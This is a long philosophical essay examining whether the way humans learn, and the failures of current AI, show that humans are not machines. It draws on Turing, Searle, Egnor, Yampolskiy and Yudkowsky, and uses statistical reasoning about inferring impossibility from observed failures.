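# Do human learning and the limits of today's AI show that humans are not machines?

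## What does it mean to say that humans are not AI?

People often argue that humans are not artificial intelligence (AI) because of how humans learn. Children go to school, and adults do science and discover things that nobody knew, whereas an AI system, on this view, only processes the data its developers gave it. Many who argue this way add that no AI could ever be like a human.

Learning has been at issue in AI since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) recounts that they worked from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every aspect of learning precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The everyday argument seems to deny that conjecture.

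Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a prominent recent statement of the argument in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The passage on learning also appeared separately as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, and NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026) quoted from it. The pope writes that AI systems have no body, undergo no experiences and do not mature through relationships. He describes what developers call learning as "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback". He grants that it can work very well but sees no inner growth in it. He also warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

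Set out in steps, the everyday argument has this form:

1. Humans learn by living: they go to school, draw on experience and do science.
2. AI does not learn in this way. It processes the data that people gave it.
3. So humans are not AI.
4. So no AI could ever be like a human.

Line 3 is a conclusion about what humans are, based on how they learn. Line 4 is a conclusion about every system anyone could build, based on the systems that exist. We need to define "AI" and "machine" before we can test either inference, because each word has several meanings in ordinary use.

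### The terms

*Current AI* means the AI systems that exist now, chiefly large language models and the agents built on them. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, so it can pursue a goal over many steps. *Narrow AI* means a system that performs one kind of task. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an artificial system that matches humans across the range of intellectual tasks. *All possible AI* means every artificial system that could be built, including designs nobody has thought of.

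People often describe all existing AI as narrow. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, does so too, and it includes systems that answer questions or generate images. The word fits a chess program much better than the general-purpose models of 2026, which can translate a letter, write software and work through a physics problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, leading systems could already pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine by the end of 2025. The report also calls their abilities "jagged", since a system that excelled on difficult tests could still fail at some basic tasks. Such uneven breadth doesn't amount to matching humans across the full range of tasks, but it means the contrast between narrow and general AI no longer separates the systems that exist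 from those that could exist, which is the distinction the everyday argument depends on.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) distinguished existing computers from possible ones. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell a machine from a person. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" at this game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. All possible AI is a wider class than imaginable digital computers, since it includes artificial systems that are not digital computers.

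In everyday speech, a *machine* is something that somebody built. In the debate over human nature, the word means any physical system whose behaviour results from the lawful working of its parts, whether or not anyone built it. *Mechanism* is the view that humans are machines in this broader sense. A mechanist need not think that people resemble laptops or language models.

In *We Aren't Just Computers*, Hertzmann accepts materialism, the view that physical laws alone govern the world, but rejects the statement that people are "just computers". He says that whether people are computers at all depends on the definition. He compares the idea that they are with the nineteenth-century discovery that people, like steam engines, burn fuel measurable in units of heat. That discovery taught people something true about calories, but it did not mean that they were engines.

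### How a large language model is trained

Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train a neural network to predict which piece of text comes next. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that the right continuation becomes more likely. Weights that capture the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry emerge because they improve the predictions, and nobody writes those rules or facts into the network by hand. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good answers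 and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. They also let it attempt mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developers train it again.

The second premise is therefore roughly right about pre-training but less accurate about post-training. When a model works through thousands of mathematics problems in post-training, feedback on its own attempts changes it. This is still adaptation to data and feedback, as the pope says, but the model is doing more than processing a fixed stock of text. How closely either kind of training resembles human learning is an empirical question.

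### Four readings of the conclusion

"Humans are not AI" can mean at least four different things:

- (a) Nobody manufactured human beings.
- (b) Humans do not work as current AI does.
- (c) Humans are not machines of any kind.
- (d) Humans can do things that no machine could do.

The evidence for (a) is the ordinary biology of reproduction. People would still be born rather than built if they learned exactly as a language model does, or never learned anything, so (a) is of little use to anyone who wants to know what a machine could do.

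Even on this reading, the boundary between humans and machines is hard to draw. Turing wanted a definition of "machine" that allowed every engineering technique, included machines whose makers could not explain how they worked, and excluded "men born in the usual manner". He found it hard to meet all three conditions at once, because a biologist might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would be inclined to call that constructing a thinking machine. He dropped the first condition and allowed only digital computers in his imitation game. Leo XIV blurs the boundary from the machine side when he describes current AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail.

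To establish reading (b), researchers would have to compare what psychologists and neuroscientists find about how people learn with what computer scientists find about how existing AI systems learn. Much of the Vatican note concerns this reading. According to the note, human intelligence develops through bodily growth, emotional responses and social interaction, whereas AI learns from vast datasets, and the two processes are "fundamentally different". Such a claim can be true of one generation of AI systems and false of the next. It is also compatible with humans being machines, since machines can work in different ways, as diesel and steam engines do.

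Defending (c) requires reason to think that something in a person is not the lawful working of physical parts. The same Vatican note says that the human person "transcends the material world through the soul". It adds that soul and body form a single nature, and that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. A defender of (c) could offer a philosophical argument for such a soul, appeal to revelation, or point to brain events that physical law could not explain. A list of differences between people and language models does not provide this kind of support, because it compares people with only one kind of machine.

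Reading (d) is a claim about everything that anyone could ever build, so it needs an impossibility argument, one based on general principles rather than observed failures. Rapaport treats AI as the study of whether cognition is computable, that is, whether a computer program could carry it out. Computability is a logical or mathematical notion, so he thinks only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. The model for such an argument is the halting problem, the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. According to Rapaport, no comparable argument about cognition has been generally accepted.

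He concludes only that no known logical or mathematical reason rules out AI's success, and he leaves physical limits aside. A proof that some human ability was not computable would also not establish (d) as stated, because it would rule out digital computers but not machines that work in some other way.

The last two readings are connected. If humans are machines in the broad sense, then at least one machine can do whatever a human can do, and (d) is false. Anyone who holds (d) must therefore either deny mechanism or restrict the claim, for example to machines that people build or to computers that run programs. But denying mechanism does not commit anyone to (d). A person might have an immaterial soul, and a machine without one might still do just as well on tests.

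### Critics of AI who accept that humans are machines

The philosopher John Searle took the restricted route in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room with writing in Chinese, which he does not know, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He argues that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

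Searle held that humans are machines, though readers sometimes take this argument to show that they are not. Asked whether a machine could think, he replied, "The answer is, obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines." He thought a man-made machine could think too, if its makers duplicated the relevant causes, for instance by producing an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours. Whether a different chemistry would also work was, he thought, an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll. He even allowed that a digital computer could think, in the trivial sense that humans think and can be described as running any number of programs. He denied only that something could think *solely* because it ran the right program. In *Is the brain’s mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) again separated that question from whether a machine can think.

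Searle therefore rejects (c), and he supports (d) only as a restricted claim about programs and understanding. He lists learning among the things that the brain's biological structure causes, so on his account a child at school is a machine that learns. His thought experiment doesn't limit performance either, since it stipulates that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's. When critics told him that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires, he replied that his only objection was that this changed the thesis he had set out to challenge.

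One weakness in Searle's position is that he assumes, as an empirical fact, that brain processes cause understanding, and does not try to prove it. His case against programs is also open to the reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand. But this dispute is about programs, and a reader can take either side and still agree that humans are machines.

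People also confuse learning with consciousness and moral status. Whether something can learn, whether it is conscious and whether it has moral status are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status even though it has not yet learned to speak. Hertzmann asks why, if people are just computers, it is wrong to kill a person and acceptable to switch off a computer. That is a good reason to doubt that people and laptops have the same moral status, but it is not evidence about how either of them learns.

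Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that humans are not fully general, a claim that sounds like the everyday conclusion but means something different. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if some agent can learn even one task that no human can. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun is confident that if a surgeon cut them in infancy and fitted a device that reconnected them in a fixed but random order, the child's visual cortex would never learn to see as well as an ordinary child's. Yampolskiy also cites existing programs that predict a person's age and smoking status from an image of the retina, or recover passwords from the sound of typing.

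These cases are better evidence of what unaided people cannot do now than of what no human could ever learn. Yampolskiy recognizes this problem and suggests showing that a task would take more than 120 years to learn at human speed. The result also depends on a definition of AGI far more demanding than the usual one. He would call a system that matched people across the range of intellectual tasks only "human-level AI". A learner with limits may or may not be a machine, so the claim neither supports nor undermines (c). It does affect the standard of comparison, because if no human can learn everything, a machine could match every human learner without being able to learn everything either.

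## Does that conclusion follow from the way humans learn?

Suppose for now that the everyday argument has its facts right: people learn by living, and AI systems learn only by adapting to data. Let L stand for the human way of learning, whatever the best description of it turns out to be. The argument then becomes:

1. All humans learn in way L.
2. No AI learns in way L.
3. So no human is an AI.

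This form is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. If some human were an AI, that person would learn in way L by line 1 and not learn in way L by line 2, which is a contradiction. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny a premise or show that a word changes its meaning within the argument.

### How "AI" changes its meaning

Researchers can observe only existing systems, so their observations support line 2 only for current AI. Line 3 then follows only in the sense that no human is a large language model or any other system now in use, which hardly anyone doubted. People who use the argument usually want to conclude that humans are not machines of any kind, or that no machine could ever do what humans do. For that, line 2 would have to cover every machine, including those nobody has built. The argument looks convincing because it equivocates on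 "AI", which we take to mean existing systems when we check the premise and all possible systems when we read the conclusion.

By the same reasoning, people are not machines because they can play chess and a pocket calculator cannot. Both premises are true, but they prove only that people are not pocket calculators. Concluding that people are not machines would also require that no machine can play chess, which is false. The reasoning would even prove that a chess computer is not a machine, since it too can do something a pocket calculator cannot.

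Large language models are among the most capable machines in existence, so they are better evidence than a calculator of what machines can do. A defender could therefore object that the calculator is an unfair choice. But an argument that relies on this evidence generalizes from a sample of machines to all of them, so its strength depends on how well the sample represents the rest.

In *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (Mind Matters, 2025), Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, draws a conclusion about all future AI systems from existing ones. He notes that patients keep a single personality after surgeons separate the two halves of their brain, whereas a computer split in two no longer works as before. He also says that some people live fairly normal lives without a cerebellum, while AI systems need all their hardware. These contrasts concern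 existing computers, some of which already keep running when a disk or a processor fails. Even if the contrasts held for every existing computer, they would not show that AI can never become human.

Some of Stevens's evidence is only about humans, such as reports of vivid experiences from patients whose brains showed no measurable activity. That evidence is contested, but if it were sound, it would support the claim that humans are not machines, with no need to compare them with computers.

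### The argument on each reading

The argument succeeds on reading (b), that humans do not work the way current AI does, because the premise and the conclusion are then about the same systems. If the facts are as we have supposed, people and current AI differ at least in how they learn, and a psychologist who wanted to use a language model as a stand-in for a child would need to know that. People and AI might still be alike in other ways, such as how they process a sentence once they have learned the language.

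On reading (a), that nobody manufactured human beings, the facts about learning do no work, since the evidence is the biology of reproduction.

Reading (c), that humans are not machines of any kind, raises a harder problem. Line 2 now means that no machine, in the broad sense, learns in way L. To establish this by surveying machines, we must first decide whether to include people. If people are machines, then some machines already learn in way L, and line 2 is false. If we exclude people because they are not machines, we have assumed the conclusion. The argument is still valid, but an undecided person has no reason to accept its conclusion without separate support for line 2.

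Reading (d), that humans can do things no machine could do, requires line 2 to mean that no machine *could* learn in way L. Even then, a machine might have the same abilities without learning them that way, as a calculator multiplies without the months of practice a pupil needs. A defender can reply that learning in way L is itself the thing no machine could do, but must still show that no machine could learn that way.

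### Turing and the undistributed middle

Some versions of the argument are invalid, such as this one: if people learned only by statistical adaptation to data, they would be machines; they do not learn only in that way; so they are not machines. In 1950, Turing discussed an argument of the same form, about rules instead of learning, which he called "the argument from informality of behaviour".

The objection starts from the fact that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights show at once. Stopping may be safest, but that decision could create some further difficulty. Turing agreed with all of this, but he saw a "glaring" undistributed middle in the rest of the argument, which he reconstructed roughly as follows: if each man had a definite set of rules by which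 he regulated his life, he would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules, so men cannot be machines.

The middle term of an argument appears in both premises and links the other two terms. It can link them only if at least one premise is about everything the middle term applies to; otherwise it is "undistributed". Zentralwerkstatt's *A Syllogism in Turing's 1950 Paper* gives an example: all students carry backpacks, and my grandfather carries a backpack, so my grandfather is a student. The middle term is "carries a backpack". Neither premise is about everyone who carries one, so the grandfather may carry a backpack without being a student.

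Turing's example fits this pattern once we reword its first premise. "Anyone with complete rules would be a machine" is equivalent to "everything that is not a machine lacks complete rules". Men also lack complete rules. Men and non-machines therefore have a feature in common, like the grandfather and the students, but some machines may have that feature too. (Zentralwerkstatt's own reconstruction goes wrong here, since it ends with the conclusion that all men *are* machines, the opposite of what Turing's opponents wanted to prove.)

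To make the argument valid, its defender would have to add that every machine has complete rules of conduct. For the version about learning, the defender would have to add that every machine learns only by statistical adaptation to data. But line 2 needed the same kind of claim about all machines on reading (c), so the repaired argument has the same weakness.

Turing also suspected that people were confusing two kinds of rule. He used "rules of conduct" for precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on, and "laws of behaviour" for laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If the argument is about laws of behaviour, the missing premise is no longer a problem, because Turing accepted that every machine operates under such laws. The weak point is then the claim that humans have no complete laws of behaviour.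 We can easily convince ourselves that no complete rulebook for conduct exists, but we find laws of nature by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough to conclude that none exist.

Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. The program followed fixed instructions throughout, so an observer who found no law in its behaviour and concluded that there was none would have been wrong.

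The objection also compares rules for what a person *ought* to do with rules for what a machine *will* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes this as slippage between "ought" and "will". If the world is deterministic, rules for what each will do exist for both people and machines, even if nobody can write them down. If the world is not deterministic, such rules exist for neither, since engineers can let a machine take input from a random physical process. As for what each ought to do, the only apparent reason to treat people and machines differently is the assumption that norms could not apply to a machine, which begs the question.

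The everyday argument also often compares descriptions of different kinds. "She learned French from her grandmother" describes what a person did and experienced, while "The algorithm adjusts the weights" describes how the parts of a system work. A like-for-like comparison would be between the adjustment of weights and whatever changes in the connections between the girl's nerve cells. The story about the grandmother can be true whether or not those cells, working according to natural laws, account for everything that happened, so we cannot tell from it whether the girl is a machine.

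### Making the premise true by definition

A defender who cannot support line 2 by observation can try to make it true by how they define "learn". The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor did this in a series of essays, beginning with *Can machines really learn?* (Mind Matters, 2018). He imagines a teacher who leaves a mathematics reference book on a classroom table. Over months of use, the binding cracks where students open it most, so the book begins to fall open at the chapters they need. The teacher can also crack the binding on purpose at chapters he wants them to read. The book becomes a better tool, but nobody would say, except as a metaphor, that it has learned anything. Egnor holds that computers "learn" in the same way, because use reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others, and that only the people who use them really learn.

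The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected that a book cannot do basic things a computer does, such as compare two values and act differently depending on the result. In *Machines really can learn!* (Mind Matters, 2018), Egnor answered that a computer merely makes the process harder to see, and added the example of a baseball glove that had gradually taken the shape of his hand. Shallit also complained that Egnor had not defined "mind" or "learn", and argued that human brains learn by reinforcement and suppression too.

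In *Do either machines—or brains—really learn?*, Egnor defines a mind as the ability to have thoughts, which are always about something, such as a cat. He defines knowledge as thought that corresponds to reality, and learning as the acquisition of new knowledge. He adds that only living things have minds, so only living things can learn. He argues that a person learns using the brain, and that saying the brain itself learns mistakes a part for the whole, like saying that lungs breathe or legs walk.

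On this account, no observation of a machine could show that it had learned. Suppose that engineers built a robot that attended school for ten years, asked good questions, corrected its own mistakes and later discovered a new drug. Egnor could still say that the robot had only changed in useful ways and that its users had done the learning. Because no success by a machine could count against his claim, the failures of machines can't support it, and the facts that made the everyday argument persuasive, such as current AI's reliance on data and lack of a childhood, become irrelevant. The claim also doesn't help us predict what machines will be able to do, because the robot would discover the same drug whether or not we called the process learning. *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)* argues similarly that an abacus, however many beads we add, remains a pile of wood that might "learn" any task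 that requires no intellect, and even simulate an animal, but would never know truth.

The definition also doesn't show that humans are not machines. A mechanist thinks humans are both living things with minds and machines, so a mechanist can accept that only living things with minds can learn. A mechanist can also accept Egnor's point about parts and wholes. He compares learning to breathing and walking, which whole animals do through the physical working of their lungs and legs. If learning belongs to the whole person in the same way, the whole person may still be a physical system.

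Egnor's stronger argument is that matter is never inherently about anything other than itself. If that is true, and thoughts are about things, then thoughts are not material, which directly supports reading (c). Many philosophers reject the claim about matter and try to explain how a physical state can be about a cat, for instance through its causal links with cats. But this dispute is about thought in general, so it would be the same even if humans were born knowing everything they would ever know.

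Even a successful case for an immaterial mind would not show that a machine could never have one. Turing considered the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul. He replied that this seemed to restrict God's omnipotence, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine if He saw fit. He added that people who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Turing called this reply "mere speculation" and was not impressed by theological arguments on either side.

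In computer science, "machine learning" means roughly that a system gets better at a task through training. A commenter in the online discussion *Egnor Versus Shallit* agreed with Egnor that people learn, rather than brains, but pointed out that "machine learning" is a term of art with a well-known meaning, whether or not machines can learn. It is fine to use "learn" in Egnor's narrower sense, but machines that never learn in that sense can still improve.

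### The opposite mistake

It is equally a mistake to infer that we are AI because AI behaves as we do. The philosopher Matt Segall, quoted by Voices of VR, warns that large language models tempt people to see their own thoughts as "statistical echoes" of training data. According to Stevens, scientists who think the mind is a product of the brain make a similar inference, that AI can equal the mind because both are only matter and energy. That conclusion does not appear in the statements he quotes from Carl Sagan and others. The inference is another undistributed middle, since a brick is also matter and energy but cannot equal the mind.

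Researchers can make a subtler version of the mistake. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how neuroscientists reason when they use neural networks as models of the brain. A typical study shows the same pictures to people and to a network, and then measures how closely activity in the network correlates with brain scans or with people's answers. Guest and Martin found that the literature often seemed to rely on the following argument:

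1. If a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human data.
3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument's form is valid, but they argue that nobody really believes line 1 when it is stated plainly. They cite a cautionary paper by Meijer (2021), which reported that neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Scientists can reasonably believe the converse, that if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with human data. But with that premise the argument is invalid because it commits the mistake of *affirming the consequent*, which is reasoning from "if Q then P" and "P" to "Q". For example, if it rained in the night, the street will be wet, but a cleaning truck may also have wet the street.

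Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers do not apply line 1 consistently. People can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no human sees the change, and a network will then classify it as a gibbon. By line 1, a model that fails to do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Yet when a network fails in this way, researchers usually say instead that it needs different training or some extra mechanism. A network's success should not be enough to show that it is like us if its failure does not show otherwise.

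Guest and Martin's main example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look the same and tell the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the fact that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Someone who knew that the clockwork clock needs winding might wrongly conclude that the digital one does too, because both tell the time. Guest and Martin argue that it is the same error to infer that a machine is a person because it has passed the Turing test, as Turing's imitation game is now called. They also warn against likenesses so general that they explain nothing. A neural network and a brain both transform their input in complicated ways, but this is true of everything a brain does, so it doesn't explain how the brain does it.

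Researchers who use these models have a reasonable reply. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out that neural networks perform visual tasks and make predictions that anyone can test on any image. If each network expresses a different hypothesis, a match with human data can favour one network over its rivals without proving that it works as the brain does. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) likewise treat this modelling as a continuing research programme, which has drawn both praise and criticism.

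Guest and Martin accept part of this. They call neural networks highly useful models, and they acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But such inference works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect the field doesn't have them yet. A close match between a network and a brain is therefore some evidence of a shared mechanism. The strength of that evidence depends on which other mechanisms would have produced the same match.

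## Can a limit of today's AI be extended to all possible AI?

The everyday argument infers from the failures of existing systems that no AI could ever be like a human. In 1950 Turing discussed this kind of inference under the heading "arguments from various disabilities". The objector grants that machines can do everything Turing has mentioned but insists that nobody will ever make one do X. The suggestions Turing lists for X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

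He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he believed that most of the claims came from "scientific induction", drawing general conclusions from observed cases. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, and each behaves in only a few ways. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines must be like that.

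Turing replied that many of these limits came from the very small storage capacity of most machines. He measured capacity as the logarithm, to base two, of the number of states a machine can be in. By this measure, a wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6, and the Manchester computer had about 165,000. He thought the complaint that machines lack variety just meant that they had little storage, since even a capacity of a thousand digits had been very rare until recently. People who had seen only such machines knew only what a machine could do with little storage. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has nearly 800,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer.

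Turing also compared the objectors to English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children's evidence is accurate and may be plentiful, but it all comes from one place. Turing concluded that human works and customs are poor material for induction, and that reliable results require us to investigate a "very large part of space-time". That seems too strict, because a child who had met just one person from each of twenty countries would have learned that not everybody speaks English.

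Turing suspected that some people who said a machine could never do X were really objecting about consciousness, rather than reasoning by induction from existing machines. When he described how a machine might do X, they were often unimpressed, because any mechanical method seemed to them "rather base". If he was right, a machine that did X would not change their minds.

### When induction works

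We can extend a finding from a sample to a class if the sample represents the class, or if we know that what we found has a cause shared by every member of the class. A cook who has stirred the soup can judge the whole pot from one spoonful because the spoonful represents the rest. A chemist who melts a few pieces of pure copper can state the melting point of all pure copper because the melting point depends on how copper atoms bond, and they bond in the same way in every piece.

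We can extend a limit from existing machines to all possible machines if we know that its cause applies to them all. Inventors tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, which would run forever without a source of energy. Their failures alone showed only that their own designs did not work. We can say that no design will ever work because the conservation of energy applies to every machine, including those nobody has thought of.

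John Stuart Mill described a method of finding causes called eliminative induction. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *inductive science* explains, an investigator assumes that a type of phenomenon has uniform causes, makes a revisable list of possible causes, and compares cases until only the actual cause remains. Researchers who want to know why current AI fails at a task could vary its training data, size, memory and design one at a time. If adding memory removes the failure, the cause was a lack of memory, not the fact that the system is a machine. Comparing an AI that fails at the task with a person who succeeds rules out very few causes, because the two differ in body, upbringing, memory and materials all at once.

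Existing AI systems are also a poor sample of all possible AI. There are few of them, and most of the prominent ones are large language models with closely related designs and overlapping training text, so a weakness in one often turns up in the others. Companies also mostly build what they can sell. A system that needed fifteen years of upbringing before it was useful might learn in a very human way, but few investors would pay for it, so its absence is explained more by a lack of funding than by a limit on machines. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) describes the minds that engineers have designed as "only a tiny region" of the map of possible minds. He adds that even this region includes systems that imitate individual nerve cells and systems that manipulate symbols, a variety that a survey of language models would largely miss.

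*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) points out that a trained model's ability to generalize depends on the assumption that its training data, its test data and the data it is used on all come from the same fixed distribution. When they do not, excellent test results do not guarantee good performance later. An argument from current AI to all possible AI has the same problem, because the systems that people have tested come from one distribution and the conclusion is about systems that may come from a very different one.

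### What sixty failures would show

Suppose researchers test 60 AI systems and none can do X. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.) Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the researchers want to estimate the rate of something conceivable that has not yet happened in their data. Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication that has not happened so far may still happen, and recommended a simple rule. If no events occur in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/*n*.

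The rule follows from the chance that *n* independently chosen systems all fail to do X. If a share *p* of the population can do X, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 60 systems, the limit is 3/60, or 5%.

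The 60 failures are therefore good evidence that few systems in this population can do X, but much weaker evidence that none can. If 1% of the systems could do X, the chance of 60 failures in a row would still be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. But if developers then built 1,000 more systems, each drawn independently from the same population, the chance that all of them would fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At least one would almost certainly succeed, and one success is enough to refute the claim that no AI can do X.

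These calculations also make the evidence look stronger than it is. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of success. AI systems meet neither requirement, because developers copy one another and change their methods every year. If the 60 systems were variants of five basic designs, and variants of one design always succeeded or failed together, the researchers would have only five independent cases. The upper limit would then be about 45%.

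Even a perfect random sample would give a limit only for the population it was drawn from. A surgeon who has removed 60 gallbladders without a death has learned very little about the risk of transplanting hearts. Neither the 5% nor the 0.00004 applies to AI designs outside the population sampled, where success might be much more common or might not occur at all.

### When failure is informative

We can use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much the failures should raise our confidence that no AI can do X. Suppose we start by giving this claim a probability of 50%. If the claim is true, every system so far was bound to fail. If it is false, some possible AI can do X, but there is still a probability *q* that every system so far would have failed. The updated probability of the claim is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + *q*).

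Everything now depends on *q*. If failure so far had an 80% chance anyway, the probability that no AI can do X rises only from 50% to 56%. If failure had a 20% chance, it rises to 83%. The same sum with other starting points gives the following results:

| Starting probability that no AI can do X | After failures that had an 80% chance anyway | After failures that had a 20% chance anyway |
|---|---|---|
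| 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

Failure is strong evidence that something is impossible when we would have expected success by now if it were possible. Not finding your keys is strong evidence that they aren't in the house if you have searched every room, but weak evidence if you have searched only one drawer. For abilities that well-funded developers have pursued for years, a sceptic can fairly argue that *q* is low. The usual reply is that nearly all of the recent effort went into one family of designs, which is like searching one drawer very thoroughly. For abilities that few people have tried to build, such as learning over many years in one body, *q* is surely high, so the absence of such machines is weak evidence that they are impossible.

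The starting probability matters too, as the table shows, and we can't get it from the record of failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information. One common assumption of this kind treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 60 failures, the chance that the next 1,000 systems from the same population will all fail is then 61/1,061, or about 6%. On this assumption, the chance that *no* system will ever succeed stays at zero however many failures we add, because a rate of exactly 0% is only one point among infinitely many. Anyone who gives the claim an even chance at the start must therefore have a reason other than the failures.

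### Counting possible minds

Turing thought that his objectors had seen too few kinds of machine. In an influential blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) went further and advised against any generalization about all possible minds. He asked readers to imagine a map of every mind that could exist. All humans fit into a tiny dot on it because they share one brain architecture. "AI" refers to a vastly larger space, so he compared the term to a word for everything that is not a duck.

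He then considers only minds whose complete design fits in a trillion bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are up to two to the trillionth power such designs, a number with about 300 billion digits. He writes that any claim about all of these minds has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", while any claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. "No AI can do X" is a claim about all of them, so by this reasoning we should be very reluctant to believe it.

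Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement in an online encyclopedia, assumes a billion two-way design choices instead of a trillion bits. It accepts that we can still think about what most minds would be like, but suggests that some unusual designs may lack a property that most minds have.

The argument is weak because a huge number of possible designs may not give a huge number of independent chances that one of them can do X. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many possible minds by imagining a mind with a favourite number, copying it with the next number up, and repeating this for ever. If the original mind could not do X for reasons unrelated to its favourite number, none of the copies could do X either.

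A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that counting works for a property that depends on one particular bit of the design, but is not convincing for higher-level properties. The commenter also gave an example of a universal claim that we can prove. If the minds in the trillion-bit class are computer programs, we know that none of them can solve the halting problem, because no program can, even though this claim has two to the trillionth power chances to be false.

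The example does not contradict Yudkowsky, who wrote only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property", and the commenter admitted that the limit applies to everything, not just to minds. But we know about the limit from a proof, and we could not have discovered it by counting designs. A sceptic and a defender of machine intelligence disagree about whether X is like the halting problem in this respect.

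The number of possible designs also doesn't determine how probable each one is. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares Yudkowsky's reasoning with the creationist argument that nature could never have found a working protein by chance, because so few of the many possible proteins work. That argument wrongly assumes that nature picks proteins at random from the full set, when evolution modifies what already works. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so it is fairly easy to get one from the other. Developers likewise start from existing systems and data, and what they make resembles its predecessors. Gyges is mainly attacking predictions that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but the criticism applies equally to a hopeful prediction that someone is bound to build a machine that can do X because so many designs exist.

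We also can't repair the argument by asking what share of possible minds can do X. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* shows why with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random straight line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is one third if you pick the line's two end points at random on the circle, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Choosing a line "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the method, and the same is true of choosing a mind at random.

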